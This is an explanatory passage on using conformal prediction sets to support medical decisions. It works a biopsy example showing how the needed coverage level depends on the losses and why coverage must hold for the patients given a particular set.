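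The harm from a system's misses also depends on what the doctor knows. Hullman and colleagues point out that people expect experts to contribute information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history. Misses do little damage if they fall on cases that the doctor would recognise anyway, but a system with the same coverage could be very harmful if its misses fall on cases that the doctor also finds difficult.

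The case for using prediction sets is stronger when the decision maker is cautious and doesn't trust the model's probabilities. A set may also show more clearly than a single answer with a confidence value that several diagnoses fit the evidence. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) gives a formal justification for acting on sets when the true distribution is uncertain, including when the action itself affects the outcome, as a treatment does.

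The biopsy example shows how such reasoning works. Suppose the doctor knows only that the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, and wants the action with the lowest average cost in the worst case. That cost is

(1 − α) × (highest cost among labels in the set) + α × (highest cost among all labels).

If the set is {benign mole} and coverage is 90%, the expected loss from sending the patient home could be 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The biopsy has a loss of 5, so the doctor chooses the biopsy. The doctor would do the same with any other set, so 90% sets never change the decision. At 99% coverage, the expected loss from sending the patient home could be only 1, and the set {benign mole} becomes useful. The right coverage level depends on the losses, and in this example it must be above 95%.

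This calculation is valid only if the stated coverage holds for the patients who receive that particular set, and the ordinary guarantee doesn't ensure that. A cautious doctor would therefore want evidence about those patients, such as how many of them turned out to have melanoma.
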